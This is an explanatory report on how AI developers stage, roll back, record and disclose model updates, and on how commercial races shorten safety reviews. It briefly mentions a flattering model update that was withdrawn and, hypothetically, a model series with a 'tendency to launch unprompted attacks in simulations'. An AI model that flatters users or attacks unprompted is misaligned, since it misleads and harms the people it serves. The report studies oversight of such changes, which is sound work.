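### CrowdStrike: a configuration file without stages

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. The company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New code went to staff, then early adopters, then all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Configuration files, which specified the patterns Falcon should look for, went out without these stages to allow a quick response to new attacks. These files had not received the same internal tests and reviews as code, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

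At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file that made Windows computers around the world crash. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to the file requiring the program to check a 21st value when the code supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory beyond the end of the list. Earlier files of this type had worked since March because they accepted any 21st value, so the program never tried to read it. The automatic checker passed the new file because it was written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

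CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but those that kept crashing could not easily download the correction, and people had to repair many of them by hand. About 99 percent of the Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days later.

A canary would almost certainly have caught this fault, because the fault needed no rare request or unusual user to trigger it and caused a crash that monitors could detect at once. A first group of 1,000 computers would probably have exposed it within minutes. Attackers move fast, so delaying new protection by an hour carries some risk, but the risk is small compared with ten days of repairs. CrowdStrike concluded that every such file should go out in stages, with time between them to collect data, and it gave customers more control over when they receive the files.

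AI developers face the same temptation with prompts, filters and routing rules. At least three OpenAI outages in 2026 began with configuration changes. One change, on 3 February, had passed internal tests but failed in the live system, according to OpenAI (2026). On 14 July a routing change sent too much traffic to a small part of the available capacity, and some people could not use ChatGPT on the web for about 40 minutes. OpenAI is now adding limits on how much traffic engineers can move at once during a staged release (OpenAI, 2026).

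### What makes rollback hard

Release software sometimes reinstalls a version that engineers have rolled back. Early on 25 July 2026, OpenAI rolled back a faulty configuration and restored service after about 50 minutes. Because of a bug, engineers had not properly blocked the faulty version, and an automatic deployment reinstalled it an hour and a half later, causing a second outage (OpenAI, 2026). Engineers therefore have to block the faulty version when they roll it back, and check that the block works.

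The old version may also no longer be available, because running a model takes up scarce computing capacity even if few people use it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December and that it would generally keep retiring models "two generations back" to free capacity for newer ones, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). The model will leave ChatGPT 167 days after its general release on 9 July, the date given in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

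This policy leaves OpenAI one earlier generation to return to, which is enough to undo most recent mistakes. It is less useful if both remaining generations have the same fault. For example, if OpenAI decided in January that the whole GPT-6 series shared GPT-6 Astra's tendency to launch unprompted attacks in simulations, the better-behaved GPT-5.6 Sol would already be gone from ChatGPT. The announcement also covers only named models, not earlier versions under the same name, such as the 7 October version of Luna.

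A developer can retire a model without deleting it, since storing the weights costs little compared with running the model. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 after withdrawing it. But the prompts, tools and serving software keep changing, so a model that has been out of service for months needs new tests before it returns.

Customers also adapt to a new version. A company that has rewritten its prompts for the new model may find that they work badly with the old one, so the rollback is another unplanned update. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes that customers define the behaviour they rely on and block any update that fails their tests, but an emergency rollback leaves little time for that. Even a pure repair can require adjustments. After correcting how Claude selects tokens, Anthropic warned that in rare cases users might benefit from changing one of their settings.

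Some users also grow attached to a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested until the company restored it for paying subscribers. *OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-5, GPT-4o and other older models* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged underestimating this attachment. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That would still be 100,000 people if ChatGPT had 100 million daily users.

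A faulty version can be harder to withdraw once users are attached to it, especially if the fault is flattery and they enjoy it. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update within days, before many users could get used to it. If it had waited six months, the rollback might have set off the kind of protest that brought GPT-4o back.

A developer can avoid some of this by sending only the riskiest requests to the old model. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10 percent of requests in three updates to open models. Only one update showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points. Gains were limited because the old model also got some answers wrong that the new one would have got right.

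### Rolling back or repairing forward

Engineers can also leave the new version in place and fix it, which they call repairing forward. A rollback is usually faster because nobody has to find the cause first. Faulty code caused 21.5 percent of the Microsoft incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, but engineers ended only 7.6 percent of all the incidents with a code fix and 15.2 percent with a rollback. They ended many of the others with improvised measures, such as temporarily limiting the rate of requests from a user who was overloading the service.

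Anthropic used both methods in 2025. It removed the stray characters by rolling back the configuration, but corrected the routing error with a new fix, which it began deploying on 4 September. On 9 September, Anthropic told users in *Model output quality* (2025) that the problem was resolved. It later said that the rollout was not complete until 16 September on its own platform and Google's, and 18 September on Amazon's. If the engineers had connected the error to the load-balancing change of 29 August, they could have reversed that change and probably reduced the error to about its original 0.8 percent much sooner.

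Repairing forward makes more sense than rolling back when the old version has a worse fault, such as a security hole, or can't read data that the new one has saved. It can also be quicker when a release is nearly complete. At the start of one deployment, OpenAI accidentally removed a setting that its running servers needed, and successful ChatGPT requests fell by about 35 percent at the worst point. Service recovered as the deployment finished and new servers came online.

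If the fault is in a model's weights, fixing the new version requires more training and another round of tests, so a rollback should be the default if the old version was acceptable and is still available. The Claude routing error lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix, and the company took 34 days to reverse its cut in Claude Code's reasoning effort. A developer that kept the previous version ready for only two weeks would have lost it before either problem was fixed.

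An AI developer should also practise rolling back to the previous version. CrowdStrike listed rollback tests among its improvements after the outage. The developer could regularly return a small share of traffic to the previous model for an hour to learn how long the switch takes and which customers' software no longer works with it.

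## Version records and public disclosure of changes

Engineers can return to an earlier version only if they know exactly what it consisted of. A model's name isn't enough, because the same weights behave differently with another system prompt, filter or storage format. A change record therefore has to identify the whole combination.

### What a change record contains

For the invented prompt line that limits answers to three sentences, the record might look like this:

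| Field | What the company records | What outsiders need |
|---|---|---|
| Version | A hash of the weights, prompt, filters and serving settings, before and after | A fixed identifier for each combination |
| Change | Old and new wording, reason, expected effect | "Answers are now shorter by default" |
| Time and reach | Start and end of each release stage, apps and regions affected | Dates and products affected |
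| Approval | Author, reviewer and approver, with any objections | Confirmation that a second person approved it |
| Tests | Full results, and which earlier results still apply | Published safety results for this version |

The server should store the model version's identifier with each answer. A date alone is not enough to trace a complaint, because during a staged release two customers who ask the same question in the same minute can get answers from different versions. With the identifier, engineers can sort complaints by version without reading anyone's conversation.

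A test result applies only to the combination that was tested. If a company tests its assistant and then adds the three-sentence line, its published results describe a system that customers no longer use. *Test Before You Deploy* points out that a company relying on someone else's code in ordinary software gets numbered versions, tests each one and decides when to adopt it. A hosted model, however, can change without a new version number.

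Researchers also can't always be sure which version of a model they are testing. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how two ChatGPT models respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They held 14 conversations of 20 turns with each model in the ChatGPT app and another 14 through the API, the developer interface. OpenAI offers these API versions for evaluating the models in the app, but GPT-4o in the app referred users to outside help 40 times as often as the API version did. When the team retested one API name two months later, the behaviour had reversed. The samples were small, and the API names ended in "latest", which suggests that the model behind them can change. Still, anyone who relied on the first API test would have misjudged both the app and the later API model.

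### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of how well outsiders can follow such changes. It covers nine developers that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, which run models from several developers. The developer section has 29 questions, on topics such as version names, changelogs, notice before retirement and links between safety tests and the models in use, and a separate section for hosts has four.

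One rater scored every company using public documents and ordinary API access, and linked each score to a source. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores, but did not score the companies independently. When every company scored zero on a question, the team searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4 percent, with Meta lowest at 8 points and OpenAI highest at 23. These totals are hard to interpret because they combine very different things. A developer can earn up to three points for giving long notice before it retires a model, but only one for letting outsiders match a model to its safety tests. The separate counts are more useful:

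| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Put a version or date in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keep a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Document a fixed version that customers can choose | 5 of 9 |
| Describe changes in the behaviour of existing models | 3 of 9 |
| Point out safety-relevant changes in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Name the exact version tested in the safety report | 1 of 9 |
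| Disclose which exact version the chatbot uses | 0 of 7 |
| Let outsiders confirm that the model in use is the tested one | 0 of 9 |

Most of the developers publish serious safety tests, but readers can't connect the results to the model they are using. OpenAI's forty-page safety document for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can choose a version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but they can't tell from the document whether OpenAI tested that version.

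Anthropic is the only developer that identifies which version it tested, and Abraham and Bucknall consider even this disclosure partial. The company states in its document for Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released version, but some of the figures for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Using the highest figure is a cautious way to estimate risk, but it doesn't measure what customers get.

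The last row is zero partly for technical reasons. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* mentions a cryptographic method for proving which model produced an answer, but each proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Naming the tested version takes only one line, so the other eight developers have less excuse for leaving it out. The host Replicate goes further by labelling each version with a hash and keeping old versions available. Customers can see when the label changes, but they still have to trust that Replicate runs the version on the label.

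The scorecard has small inconsistencies. The text says that four developers document changes in behaviour, but the count beside it is three. It also calls Cohere the highest-scoring provider. Cohere has the highest percentage (62.9 against OpenAI's 62.2) but not the most points, because Cohere and AI21 have no comparable chatbot and could earn only 35 of the 37 points. The 44.4 percent average comes from dividing every score by 37, including those two companies' scores. Averaging the companies' own percentages gives 45.0.

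None of this changes the main findings. A more important limitation is that nobody scored the companies a second time, and another rater might have judged borderline cases differently. The scorecard also measures only what companies publish, so a developer with excellent internal records could still score badly.

### Many models behind one name

DeepSeek introduced the API name "deepseek-chat" in May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind it over 19 months. DeepSeek kept the name so that customers' software would still work, but a customer in late 2025 could learn very little about the current model from a 2024 safety test of deepseek-chat. By April 2026 the name pointed to a model called V4-Flash, and DeepSeek (2026) announced that the name would stop working on 24 July, shortly before the scorecard came out.

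DeepSeek announced these updates, so they were not silent by Abraham and Bucknall's own definition. Customers could learn from the changelog that the model had changed, but those who needed the old behaviour also needed a fixed version they could keep using.

DeepSeek's changelog also shows that a useful entry can be short. For V4-Flash-0731, DeepSeek explained that the model had the same structure and size as the preview version and that only the later stage of its training was new. It said the change applied only to the V4-Flash API, not to the V4-Pro API or the models in its app and on its website. In November, however, DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) called a model just "deepseek-flash". Without a version number, that name could also come to refer to a series of different models.

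### Detecting changes from outside

Outsiders can look for undisclosed changes by sending a model the same prompts repeatedly. In an influential early study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. OpenAI had publicly released these as separate versions, so the study showed how much an update can change but did not uncover a hidden one. Kaplan points out that the study also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when given the same prompt again. The rate was 2.8 percent in one case and 7.0 percent in the other, so some answers would differ even without an update.

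Repeating full benchmarks is expensive. One project, DailyBench, spent $5 a day testing five models four times a day, and stopped after 40 days.

Identifying a model from very short answers is much cheaper. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for things like a random number or a favourite colour, in four languages, and recorded how often each answer came up. Each model's answers are skewed in a characteristic way, so these frequencies work like a fingerprint. The whole study cost $34.44. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the method rejected 7.3 percent of genuine models and accepted the same share of impostors.

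Errors at that rate matter when few services cheat. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 services and 50 of them secretly use another model. The method would catch about 46 of the 50 but also flag about 69 of the 950 honest ones. Most flagged services would be honest, so a flag justifies a closer check but not yet an accusation.

Other methods use statistical tests to compare two samples of a model's output. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) used one to test 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 gave answers inconsistent with the original weights. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) made this kind of test much cheaper. They looked for prompts on which two words are almost exactly tied as the most probable reply, because even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie.

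Their check sends five of these prompts three times each. If both words are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same word all three times on a given prompt with probability 2 × (½)³, or 25 percent. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is

$$0.25^5 \approx 0.001$$

or about one in 1,000. If every tie disappears at once, then, the model has almost certainly changed. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A host's public changelog confirmed one of them: Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

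The cheapest method is the hourly check of first-token probabilities from *Log Probability Tracking*, described earlier. It compares two batches of replies to a one-letter prompt:

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)} \right|$$

Here $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two batches, and $n$ is the number of different tokens. Averaging removes much of the noise from server load and hardware. If $S$ is larger than random variation would explain, something has changed. This test can detect a single step of fine-tuning.

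The next table shows the cost of checking one model every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The score is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| What the method compares | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| 50-token answers to 25 prompts (Gao, Liang and Guestrin's method) | 0.670 | $146 |
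| First words on nearly tied prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Probabilities of the first token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The third row comes from Chauvin and colleagues' later experiments on a somewhat different set of models, so small differences in score mean little. The difference in cost is far too large to be explained by the choice of models. But only 23 percent of the services that responded to the researchers returned token probabilities.

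Undisclosed changes are evidently not universal. The same monitoring found suspected changes at several hosts but none on 19 OpenAI services over a combined 6.9 years of observation.

Auditors have also tested resellers, which can save money by secretly using a cheaper model than the one the customer pays for. *KBF* (2026) tests models with questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. The method detected all 155 substitutions in a controlled test with no false alarms, then found that seven of 28 real reseller services did not match the model they advertised. Most of the mismatches involved expensive Claude models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) needed 250 requests to distinguish honest service from complete substitution among 16 models, even when the advertised model and its substitute came from the same family.

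A reseller that swaps the model on only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) runs a copy of the advertised model and counts the replies that this copy would have been very unlikely to write. In 13 of the 16 settings tested, it had at least a 69 percent chance of detecting a substitute that wrote a tenth of the replies, using 200 requests that cost less than $0.16. It flagged honest services at most 6.9 percent of the time. Two older tests detected no substitutes once they allowed for legitimate differences in settings.

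The method did worst at detecting a previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform. With ordinary settings, *API-TAIL* never detected the older release when it produced a tenth of the answers, even with 400 requests. An auditor looking for fraud could therefore miss a mixture of two neighbouring versions, which is what a developer serves during a staged release. The method also needs the advertised model's weights, so it can't check closed models such as Claude.

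All these methods can show that a model has changed, but not whether the change matters. They also work best on APIs, while most people use chatbots through an app. Kirgis and colleagues needed assistants to copy every message into ChatGPT by hand.

Terms of service are another obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking. Only Cohere's terms mention it explicitly. The other five restrict the use of their services for competing products, which a company could interpret to include benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and the press reported benchmarking as one of the reasons. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for tests done in good faith for research or oversight.

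### Which changes users need to hear about

Ferrario and Hatherley focus on people who use a system every day and have learned when to trust it. They call it "update opacity" when an expert can't tell why the new version answers the same input differently from the old one.

Since notices about every change would overload users, as mentioned earlier, their rule is to disclose an update only when the system has moved far enough from its behaviour at the start of its use:

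$$\Delta\big(m(t_0),\, m(t_i)\big) > \varepsilon$$

Here $m(t_0)$ is a set of measurements from when the system entered service, $m(t_i)$ is the same measurements after update $i$, $\Delta$ is the distance between them, and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold that suits the setting. Like the comparison with the last fully reviewed version described earlier, this check catches small changes that add up.

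Their example is a program that helps emergency doctors decide whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist hospital. An update slightly improves its overall accuracy but makes it recommend transfer more often for some elderly patients. Suppose accuracy rises from 91 to 92 percent, and the share of patients over 75 whom it recommends for transfer rises from 30 to 38 percent. If $\Delta$ adds up the changes, the distance is 9 points, which would exceed a threshold of 5 and trigger a notice. If the hospital measured only accuracy, the distance would be 1 point and the doctors would not be notified. The rule therefore works only if someone has chosen the right things to measure.

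Doctors would see a short banner on the screen where they make the decision, with a summary one click away. Auditors would get the full record. Ferrario and Hatherley also want hospitals to confirm they received the notice. Otherwise, a doctor who doesn't know about the update might misjudge a case. The developer could then show that the system met its requirements, and the hospital could show that it trained its staff, but neither could show that the doctor knew about the update.

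Under this rule, once a system has crossed the threshold, every later update that leaves it past the threshold triggers another notice, even if that update changes almost nothing. Measuring change from the last version that users were told about would avoid these repeat notices and still catch gradual change.

### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have some good reasons to withhold details. If a developer announced that its new filter was weak in a particular language, people could use that language to get around it. The developer can keep the weakness private until it is fixed, as software companies often do with security holes, and still disclose that the filter changed, when it changed, which products were affected and the overall test results. xAI did not consider even a model's exact instructions too dangerous to publish, since it put Grok's system prompts online.

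Companies have a stronger trade-secret argument for withholding training data and routing rules, which can be valuable to competitors, than for withholding a version identifier and a date, which reveal almost nothing about either. Together AI is the only one of the seven hosts in the scorecard that publishes the numerical precision of the models it hosts, so at least one company finds this disclosure commercially acceptable.

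Token probabilities are more sensitive, because research cited in *Log Probability Tracking* used them to work out a model's internal dimensions and part of its final layer. A developer could reasonably give token probabilities only to approved auditors. Everyone else could use nearly tied prompts, which need only the text of the reply.

Publishing entries need not add much work, though companies can also object that a developer that changes its systems several times a month would have many to write. The developer needs an internal record anyway to investigate faults and roll back changes, and software can copy the public fields from it. Repeating the safety tests would take far more work than publishing the entry. A developer that hasn't repeated them could write "not retested since 3 March", so that customers know to run their own tests.

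## How commercial pressure affects whether reviews happen

A company can have good rules for testing, approving and recording changes and still not follow them when it is in a hurry. Reviews of a live model compete with commercial pressure to release changes before rivals do, keep a faulty service running, and make each answer cheaper and faster. Managers may respond by giving a review fewer days, by putting the change in a category that requires less review, or by expecting anyone with doubts to prove that the change is unsafe.

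### Three pressures

Competition over release dates mostly shortens reviews. Suppose a company has planned ten days of tests for a new version and then learns that a rival will launch a similar one in four. It can still run automatic tests overnight, but it will probably drop slower work, such as long programming tasks, outside testing and having people read individual answers. A fixed launch date also makes late findings less useful. If a tester finds a fault the evening before launch, nobody has time to retrain the model, so the company must either postpone a launch it has already announced or release the model with the fault. The tester would need a very strong case to get the launch postponed.

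Pressure to keep a service running tends to put the burden of proof on the engineer who wants to switch off a feature. Everyone notices when a chatbot is off, but bad answers are scattered over many private conversations. The engineer may therefore have to show that the feature is doing serious harm, and it stays on while they collect the evidence. The same pressure gives people a reason to call an ordinary change an emergency fix. Managers at the Flixborough chemical plant restarted it without knowing why a reactor had cracked, because they wanted to resume production.

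Pressure to cut costs and waiting times often affects what a change is called. Engineers who shorten a model's reasoning or store its weights with fewer digits usually call this optimisation, which sounds as if the product stays the same. The change may then go to reviewers who check speed and error rates but not the content of the answers. The savings are also much easier to count than losses such as answers that leave out a warning, which no budget records. If a service gives 100 million answers a day and a change saves a tenth of a cent on each, every day of review costs the company $100,000.

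### How long a review should last

A simple model shows how strongly the cost of delay can affect the length of a review. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose a change contains a serious fault with probability $p$, and a review of $t$ days misses that fault with probability $e^{-kt}$, where $k$ measures how quickly the tests find faults. A missed fault costs the company $L$, and each day of delay costs it $c$. The expected total cost is

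$$C(t) = ct + pLe^{-kt}$$

Another day of review is worthwhile as long as it prevents more expected loss than it costs. The two are equal when $kpLe^{-kt} = c$, which gives the best length:

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(kpL/c)}{k}$$

We assume that $k = 0.5$, so one day of testing misses 61 percent of serious faults and two days miss 37 percent. We also assume that one change in 20 contains a serious fault and that a missed fault costs the company $40 million.

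| Whose losses count | Cost of a day's delay | Loss from a missed fault | Best review | Serious faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | $100,000 | $40 million | 4.6 days | 10% |
| The company's | $500,000 | $40 million | 1.4 days | 50% |
| Society's | $100,000 | $400 million | 9.2 days | 1% |
| Society's | $500,000 | $400 million | 6.0 days | 5% |

If a close rival raises the cost of delay from $100,000 to $500,000 a day, the review length that is best for the company falls from 4.6 days to 1.4, and a review that short misses half of the serious faults. At $1 million a day, the company does best with no review. Managers can reach these decisions without being reckless or dishonest, just by counting the company's own costs correctly.

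The lower half of the table covers the case where a missed fault costs society ten times what it costs the company. For example, someone who stops taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice bears most of the resulting loss. In this case, the best review for society is 4.6 days longer than the one the company would choose, at either cost of delay. Society's cost of delay may also be lower than the company's, because a customer who moves to a rival during the delay is a loss to the company but still has a chatbot. That would justify an even longer review, unless the update fixes something harmful.

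Managers don't know $p$ in advance, and under pressure they may choose a convenient estimate. Putting a change in a lighter category then shortens its review without anyone openly cutting it. For example, if managers decide that a change is routine and halve $p$ to 2.5 percent, the best review length at the lower cost of delay falls from 4.6 days to 3.2.

A shorter review can catch more faults, though. If better tools double $k$ to 1, the company's best review at $100,000 a day lasts three days and misses 5 percent of serious faults, half as many as before. The model also assumes that testers find the remaining faults at a steady rate. In practice, they find the obvious ones early and may need weeks to find a rare one.

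### Racing models

The calculation above treats the cost of delay as fixed, but that cost depends partly on what rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which $n$ teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity.

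Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. For each small reduction in safety, a team gains $se/\mu$ from a better chance of winning and loses $1/n$ from a higher risk of disaster if it does win. The two balance at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With $\mu$ and $e$ both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk rises to 80 percent. If enmity falls by half, the two-team race becomes completely safe, while the risk with five teams is still 60 percent.

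Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example with full enmity, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if both teams' capabilities are public. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by $e$, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions. AI companies publish test scores with almost every release, so each knows fairly well how close its rivals are.

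In the review model, a close rival corresponds to a high cost of delay. But Armstrong and colleagues describe a single race whose winner gets everything, while AI companies release new versions every few weeks and can win back customers they lose. The race model therefore suits a flagship launch better than an edit to a system prompt, which could usually wait three days without much effect on the competition.

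A more recent model, in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), covers a longer period of development. Three companies divide their chips among customers, capability research and safety research, starting with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finishing with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule on research. Each company gains from arriving early but counts only its own share of the danger it adds. If only one company slows to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals slow just part of the way, so it achieves much less than the rule would.

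Gan took the 18-month assumption from a published scenario and set the strength of competition so that racing companies would put half of their chips into research. Gan's model can show how much difference a common rule would make if companies raced this fast, but not whether they do. Its treatment of chips is also useful for understanding more ordinary reviews. Testing a changed AI model takes chips that could be serving customers, so a review becomes more expensive when demand is high.

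Both models assume that companies respond rationally to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave by analysing the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. The unsafe choice immediately paid more but raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

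The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that a player's general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. In an analysis they had not planned, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just played safe, players who were further ahead took fewer risks, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how people treat risks to customers.

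### How a lower standard becomes normal

In racing models, somebody weighs the risk and accepts it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a different process when she studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which she called the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions the departure becomes the new standard. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are vulnerable to the same process.

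Research on accidents describes four mechanisms. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. A run of successes makes people feel safe. Departments and reporting lines keep warnings from the people who could act on them, even when nobody is hiding them. Regulators gradually become too close to the companies they oversee.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would fail. NASA launched anyway, and *Challenger* broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven crew members. Engineers had recorded damaged seals on earlier flights, but each safe return seemed to confirm that the damage was acceptable, and the launch had already been delayed several times. NASA should have had to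 show that the launch was safe, but by that evening the burden of proof had shifted to the engineers who opposed it.

A run of successful updates is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a company releases 20 updates without a serious fault, the true rate of serious faults could be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A product team can easily use such a record to argue for a shorter review next time. Barkett and colleagues also warn that a staged release can reverse the burden of proof when moving to the next stage is the default and a halt requires evidence of failure.

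The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a company can avoid a fuller review by modifying an old design. After Airbus announced its A320neo, Boeing put larger engines on the existing 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. Boeing could also certify the result as a variant of an approved aircraft, which spared airlines the cost of simulator training for their pilots.

The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS was at first a minor system for rare situations, but Boeing later gave it more power and let it depend on a single sensor. Each time, someone judged the change acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings led MCAS to push the noses of two aircraft down repeatedly, and both crashed. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on behalf of the US aviation regulator,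 whose managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns.

AI developers can make the same mistake if they keep a model's name and compare each new version only with the one before it. Unlike Boeing, they often don't need an outside body to agree that the change is small.

Barkett and colleagues use the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as their third case. Operators handled routine faults with informal workarounds because they couldn't treat every fault as a possible emergency and still run the plant. The workarounds became normal practice, and the written procedures no longer described how people worked. An AI company that patches its prompts to keep a service running could drift from its written procedures in the same way.

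Investigators documented all three cases well because they ended in disaster. The cases show how the process works but not how often it leads to an accident, since organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves left no comparable record. Barkett and colleagues accept that their evidence from AI companies is also consistent with organisations learning as they go. They suggest checking whether a company revises its safety policy after new safety findings, which would point to learning, or after moves by competitors, which would point to normalisation.

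This test gives a mixed result for the best-known revisions. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments to avoid rushed tests, which looks like learning. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's most serious danger levels. That also looks like learning, though the rewrite could still produce weaker rules. Anthropic's February 2026 revision was a response to competition.

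### Reports of shortened testing

The most direct evidence that companies shorten reviews is about new models. In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned as a leader of OpenAI's long-term safety team. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, replied that it was fine if safety work delayed releases.

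Eleven months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from six months for GPT-4 to days for the o3 model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development, security tests come under pressure*. The newspaper's sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that there were eight sources, who also said the tests had become less thorough. One current tester called the new schedule reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

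OpenAI replied that automated tests had allowed it to work faster, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. Better tools can make a review both shorter and more reliable, but automated tests mostly find problems that people have already described. Testers discovered some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). If such a discovery takes 60 days on average, a five-day test has about an 8 percent chance of making it.

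By July 2026, complaints about short testing periods had spread. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers said they were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit, so they couldn't use all of the time they had. Larger tests had also become very expensive. One testing firm wanted to use unpublished software flaws in a cybersecurity test and found that each could cost $50,000 to $100,000.

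Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, said these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily. Testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. An outside tester who demands two more weeks before a launch may not be invited to test the next model.

Staff testimony is mixed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly. But Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Four months is a short time in which to see that happen. Coxon feared that growing pressure would lead companies to "skip steps in the oversight process". Critics of Anthropic can cite this as a prediction by someone who knew both companies, but not as an eyewitness account of a skipped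 review.

### What companies promise if their rivals are careless

Some safety frameworks openly make a company's precautions depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These are serious conditions, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

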